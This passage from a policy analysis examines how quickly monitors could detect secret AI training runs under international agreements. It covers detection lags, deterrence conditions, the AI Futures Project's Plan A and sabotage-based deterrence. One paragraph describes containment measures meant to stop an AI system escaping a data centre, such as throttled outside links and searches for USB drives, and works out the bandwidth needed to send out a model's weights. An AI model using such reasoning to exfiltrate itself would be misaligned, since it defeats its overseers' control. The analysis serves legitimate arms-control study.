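The same ratio explains why slow monitoring could be good enough in the nuclear case. Early inspections missed secret facilities, but Baker reports that every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Those programmes took years, which gave other channels time to work.

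The violator chooses which of the three kinds of project to run, so averaging them overstates the chance of detection. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues argue that a monitoring system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational violator will go where the risk is lowest. By that reasoning, with a 12-month lag, the chance of a first signal before the run ends is 22 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent. Monthly chip sampling at declared sites would raise the 22 per cent to 44 per cent, because the converted building would then be the best place to hide.

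This argument assumes that the violator can choose among all three options. A state without a large data centre cannot switch one to secret training, and a state without a spare industrial building near a power supply may have to build a new site. An analyst should therefore identify which options the suspected state has and use the lowest chance of detection among them.

### Common mistakes

With a 12-month lag, an analyst who counts only from the start of the run, ignoring 18 months of preparation at a new site, will put the chance of discovery before the run ends at 22 per cent when it is 83 per cent. The opposite mistake is to count preparation that monitors had no chance to see. If the state finished its hidden site before monitoring began, the analyst should count only from the start of the run, and 22 per cent is correct.

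The lag in the formula should run until someone recognises the site, which could have taken 18 months or more at Ajman. Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites now provide high-resolution images every day, but using the one-day interval between images as the lag would wrongly make discovery within a week almost certain for any project.

Allison and Herzog assume that new secret nuclear programmes begin at a rate of 0.05 a year. To support this, they count four programmes that were discovered between 1991 and 2024 and exclude two of them that began before 1991, which gives a rate of 0.06 a year. The count omits any programme that nobody found, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

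As with the chip diversions, recorded lags are too short because they leave out undiscovered projects, but an analyst can correct for this. Suppose monitors find five projects after an average of ten months, while five others stay hidden throughout the 24-month study. The discovery rate is the number of discoveries divided by the total months that all ten projects stayed hidden, 5/(50 + 120), which gives an average lag of 34 months. Nobody knows how many projects are still hidden, so the analyst has to try several numbers. With two hidden projects instead of five, the average lag is about 20 months.

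## What discovery is worth after training has ended

In the worked estimate with a 12-month average lag, monitors had no chance of confirming a secret run in a switched data centre before training ended, and an 8 per cent chance in a converted building. If discovery had no value after training, an agreement would offer almost no protection against either kind of project. The value of a late finding depends on what the state can do with its model before discovery, and on whether the prospect of being discovered would have deterred it from starting.

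### What the state keeps

The finished model from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters, is a 0.8-terabyte file, so a state could store copies in several places within a day. Inspectors can reduce a state's plutonium stock by removing some of it, but a state that hands over its model can keep a copy, and no inspection can prove that it hasn't.

Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can hold this model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers leave memory free for the calculations. The two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of the power at which a site starts to become recognisable in satellite images. Together they contain 16 H100s, and the draft treaty requires registration only above that number.

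Destroying the cluster would undo only part of the work, because the state's engineers would remember which experiments failed and could repeat the run more cheaply. They could also use the model to generate training data for a smaller successor.

Monitors could try to keep the model inside the building. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes declared data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out a model would take decades, and with guards who search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to stop an AI system from escaping, but they would also make it harder for an owner to move the model. For a 0.8-terabyte model to take 20 years to send, the connection would have to be limited to about 1.3 kilobytes a second, or some 200 words of text. A site that serves customers sends out far more, so such a limit would suit only research sites or much larger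 models, and nobody would enforce it at a hidden site.

### What a late finding can still stop

Two servers can run a model for a small group of users, but using it across an economy or an army takes many more chips. Ten thousand copies of the example model would take 160,000 H100s and roughly 300 megawatts, so the state would again need the power lines, cooling equipment and chip purchases that monitors look for. The state could instead run the model alongside permitted ones in its declared data centres, but auditors who re-ran samples of the declared work might notice that the outputs came from a different model.

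Training a successor also takes a large cluster, and without a successor the model goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, other developers can match a secret 10^26 FLOP model a year later with 10^25 FLOP. But if a treaty stops them from training, the secret model stays ahead.

Turning a model into military power would probably also require visible construction. Commenting online on a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, one person argued that a state would have to build robots, drones and more chips, and that its rivals would notice and bomb them. The commenter added that this protection weakens in a world already full of chips and robots, because the secret model could use the existing ones.

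### When the prospect of discovery is enough

Cryptographers have a name for a party that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it: a covert adversary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from work by Aumann and Lindell and applies it to AI agreements. Monitors don't have to make every secret computation impossible. They need to make cheating a bad bet, which it is when

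chance of discovery × penalty > gain from cheating.

This version assumes that the state keeps its gain even if monitors find the run, as it would if they found it after the state had copied the model. If they always find it early enough to stop it, the state gains only when it escapes discovery, and the condition becomes

chance of discovery × penalty > (1 − chance of discovery) × gain.

The table shows the chance of discovery above which cheating stops paying.

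| Penalty compared with the gain | If discovery comes too late to stop the run | If discovery stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | No chance is high enough | 67% |
| Twice as large | 50% | 33% |
| Four times as large | 25% | 20% |
| Nine times as large | 11% | 10% |

Early discovery matters most when the penalty is weak. A state that expects only mild sanctions will accept them to get the model, so other states have to stop the run. When the penalty is severe, the timing of discovery makes little difference.

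Discoveries made years after a run ends also count towards the chance of detection in the first condition. For a switched data centre with an average lag of 36 months, monitors have an 8 per cent chance of a first signal before a three-month run ends. If only those discoveries counted, the penalty would have to be more than 11 times the gain to deter the state. Over five years, the same detection rate gives an 81 per cent chance, so a penalty about a quarter larger than the gain would be enough, even though the state keeps its model.

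The five-year figure is probably too high, because it assumes that monitors are as likely to discover the project after the run as during it. Once training ended, staff would still know what they had done, but the state could delete the logs and return the chips to ordinary work. A penalty five years away may also do little to deter a leader who expects to have left office by then, and a state that had gained a large military advantage from its model might be able to ignore it.

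A state's own estimate of its chances of being discovered matters more for deterrence than the true odds. Intelligence agencies that conceal how well they can find secret projects protect their sources but give up some of the deterrent effect. The nuclear record is mixed evidence. Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq all started secret facilities despite the risk of discovery, but nobody can count the governments that considered one and decided against it.

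### The case for tolerating slow detection

The most developed argument that slow monitoring is acceptable comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group, which had published a widely read forecast of AI disaster in 2025, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

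Under the deal, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in sites too large to hide and sales records would lead to many of the others.

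The forecasters then estimate how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the American search for the chips are competent. Their 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. American agencies might still strongly suspect a violation.

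Even these small percentages represent a lot of compute, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The table converts shares of that total into cluster sizes and gives run lengths at 40 per cent utilisation. The second row is the cluster in the forecasters' story of a secret Chinese project, and the third is the median estimate that a commenter quoted from their analysis.

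| Share of world capacity | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 19 days | 193 days |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 10 days | 103 days |

Even the smallest of these clusters is four times the size of the one in the worked example, and it could exceed the highest proposed training limit, 10^27 FLOP, in under five months. Under this argument, a large forbidden run could therefore finish before anyone has proof of it. The forecasters think such a run would do little harm, because the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

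In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the open developers have some 200 times as much computing for research as a secret project with 500,000. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as for final training runs, so those with little of it learn slowly.

One reader worked out that the secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do what racing developers would have done in one. The AI Futures Project answered that the secret project has far less computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, one year's work would take 200 years. An estimate of a little over a decade must therefore assume that the secret project gets much more out of each chip or learns a lot from others.

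If the ten-year figure is right, monitors have far more time than a training run lasts. In the constant-rate model, an average lag of 36 months gives a 96 per cent chance of a first signal within ten years, and any average lag below about 52 months gives at least a 90 per cent chance. If one project in five were impossible to detect, the 96 per cent chance would fall to 77 per cent.

One commenter suggested that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a secret ten-year project would have to replace its whole cluster at least once, giving monitors another set of purchases to notice.

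The forecasters also expect detection to improve. In their scenario, lie detectors and better ways of auditing AI work make the two governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. They think monitors would very likely find a project of this size even without these tools, though they are less sure of that. They put the chance of lie detectors like those in the scenario at about two in three.

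The AI Futures Project gives a secret project in this scenario less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth starting. With a 10 per cent chance of success, and if every failure were punished, cheating would not be worthwhile when the penalty exceeded a ninth of the gain. But a project can also be too slow to win and never be found. If half of the failures went unpunished, the penalty would have to exceed two-ninths of the gain, which is a lot when the prize is lasting military superiority.

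### How the decade could shrink

The plan would help a secret project by requiring AI companies to publish how they train their models. This is meant to let outsiders spot dangerous practices, but the secret project's developers could read the same papers. The forecasters respond that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, so they would let AI advance mainly through more computing while regulators hold back research on algorithms.

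One member of the group has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because mandatory publication alone would not discourage enough research. A commenter who would rather dismantle the chip factories doubted that regulators could slow that progress more than twofold. If the commenter is right, the secret project would need less than the estimated decade.

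A single large breakthrough would be worse. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, as many as one H100. If someone found a learning algorithm that used chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, 500,000 hidden chips could be enough for a decisive advantage, even if the rest of the world had 200 times as many. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would probably know about such an algorithm and could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain on its own.

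The forecasters say a secret project becomes much more worrying if the deal starts late. Their scenario begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and they think an earlier start would be better still. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the median date for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, and automated coding would presumably come sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for auditing data centres should take one to two years to get ready. If governments started work on it in early 2027, it would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029, leaving little or none of the one-year margin before automated coding.

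The estimate of how much a state could hide is also difficult to check. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), more than the secret project has in the scenario. These chips are only about 0.3 per cent of the scenario's world total, which is consistent with the forecasters' range. However, the estimate suggests that a state could reach the middle of the range without diverting any legally bought chips, if it could gather the smuggled ones in one place. The forecasters also have doubts about their model and different intuitions about detection, which is another reason to treat the range as a rough guide.

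Another objection, from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that China would benefit from signing a deal and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would get the same benefit by complying, and a secret project would put that benefit at risk. The objection is a better reason to doubt a state's motives for signing than to expect it to cheat.

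Late discovery is least tolerable under the strictest bans, because a hidden project's advantage depends on what the other parties are allowed to do. In Plan A, open developers keep advancing, so a hidden model soon falls behind models that anyone can use. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under its plan but might give a large one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. In that case, by 2040 a hidden project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress.

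### What a month of delay costs

The harm from a late finding depends on how much a developer can achieve each month. If AI tools doubled the pace of AI research, for example, a developer could make as much progress during a six-month confirmation process as it can now in a full year.

A state that already had a strong model could get some of that benefit in secret, although a project with a few hundred thousand chips would still progress more slowly than a leading company. Delay would do the most harm at a switched data centre owned by a leading developer, where the chips, staff and AI assistants are already in place.

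Another way to measure the harm from late detection is to compare the lag with one country's lead over another. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued at full speed, China would catch up after eight months. With an average detection lag of 12 months and six more for confirmation, a firm finding would come about ten months after that. This is the worst case, because full speed needs far more chips than a hidden cluster would have.

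### Threats to disable a rival's project

If a secret project could cause human extinction, as the draft treaty's drafters fear, no later penalty can make up for a missed run. Discovery then counts only if it comes early enough to stop the project.

Some deterrence proposals need early discovery for a different reason. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat works only if the state can find the project, and it loses most of its deterrent effect once copies of the finished model exist elsewhere.

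Under the worked estimate, a state that waited for a confirmed finding could seldom carry out such a threat in time, except against a new site. Acting on the first signal would improve its chances, but attacking on every such signal would mostly hit data centres with no secret training run.

Plan A includes a threat that can work even if a secret run is discovered late. Under what the AI Futures Project calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, each side gives the other a way to destroy its new chips, either by fitting kill switches or by building data centres in third countries. American data centres might go to Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones to Canada. The threat is to declared chips, so it doesn't depend on finding the secret site. Destroying those chips would punish a violation, but it wouldn't stop the secret run or remove a finished model.

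*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this deterrent is weaker than nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see one. A dangerous AI project would more likely come to light through a panel of experts who disagreed. The critique adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's chips. A country whose economy depended less on AI might start destroying chips to gain an advantage.

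The group replied that its loose arrangement would still be better than none, and invited proposals for a better one. The objection about warning signs is harder to answer, because a government would hesitate to destroy a large part of both economies on ambiguous evidence, and a cheating state would know that.

A treaty that had to catch every secret run before it ended would need the most intrusive monitoring, and the US and China might refuse to sign it. An article in War on the Rocks considers a rule that would require both countries to declare large training runs in advance. It argues that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, but limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks.
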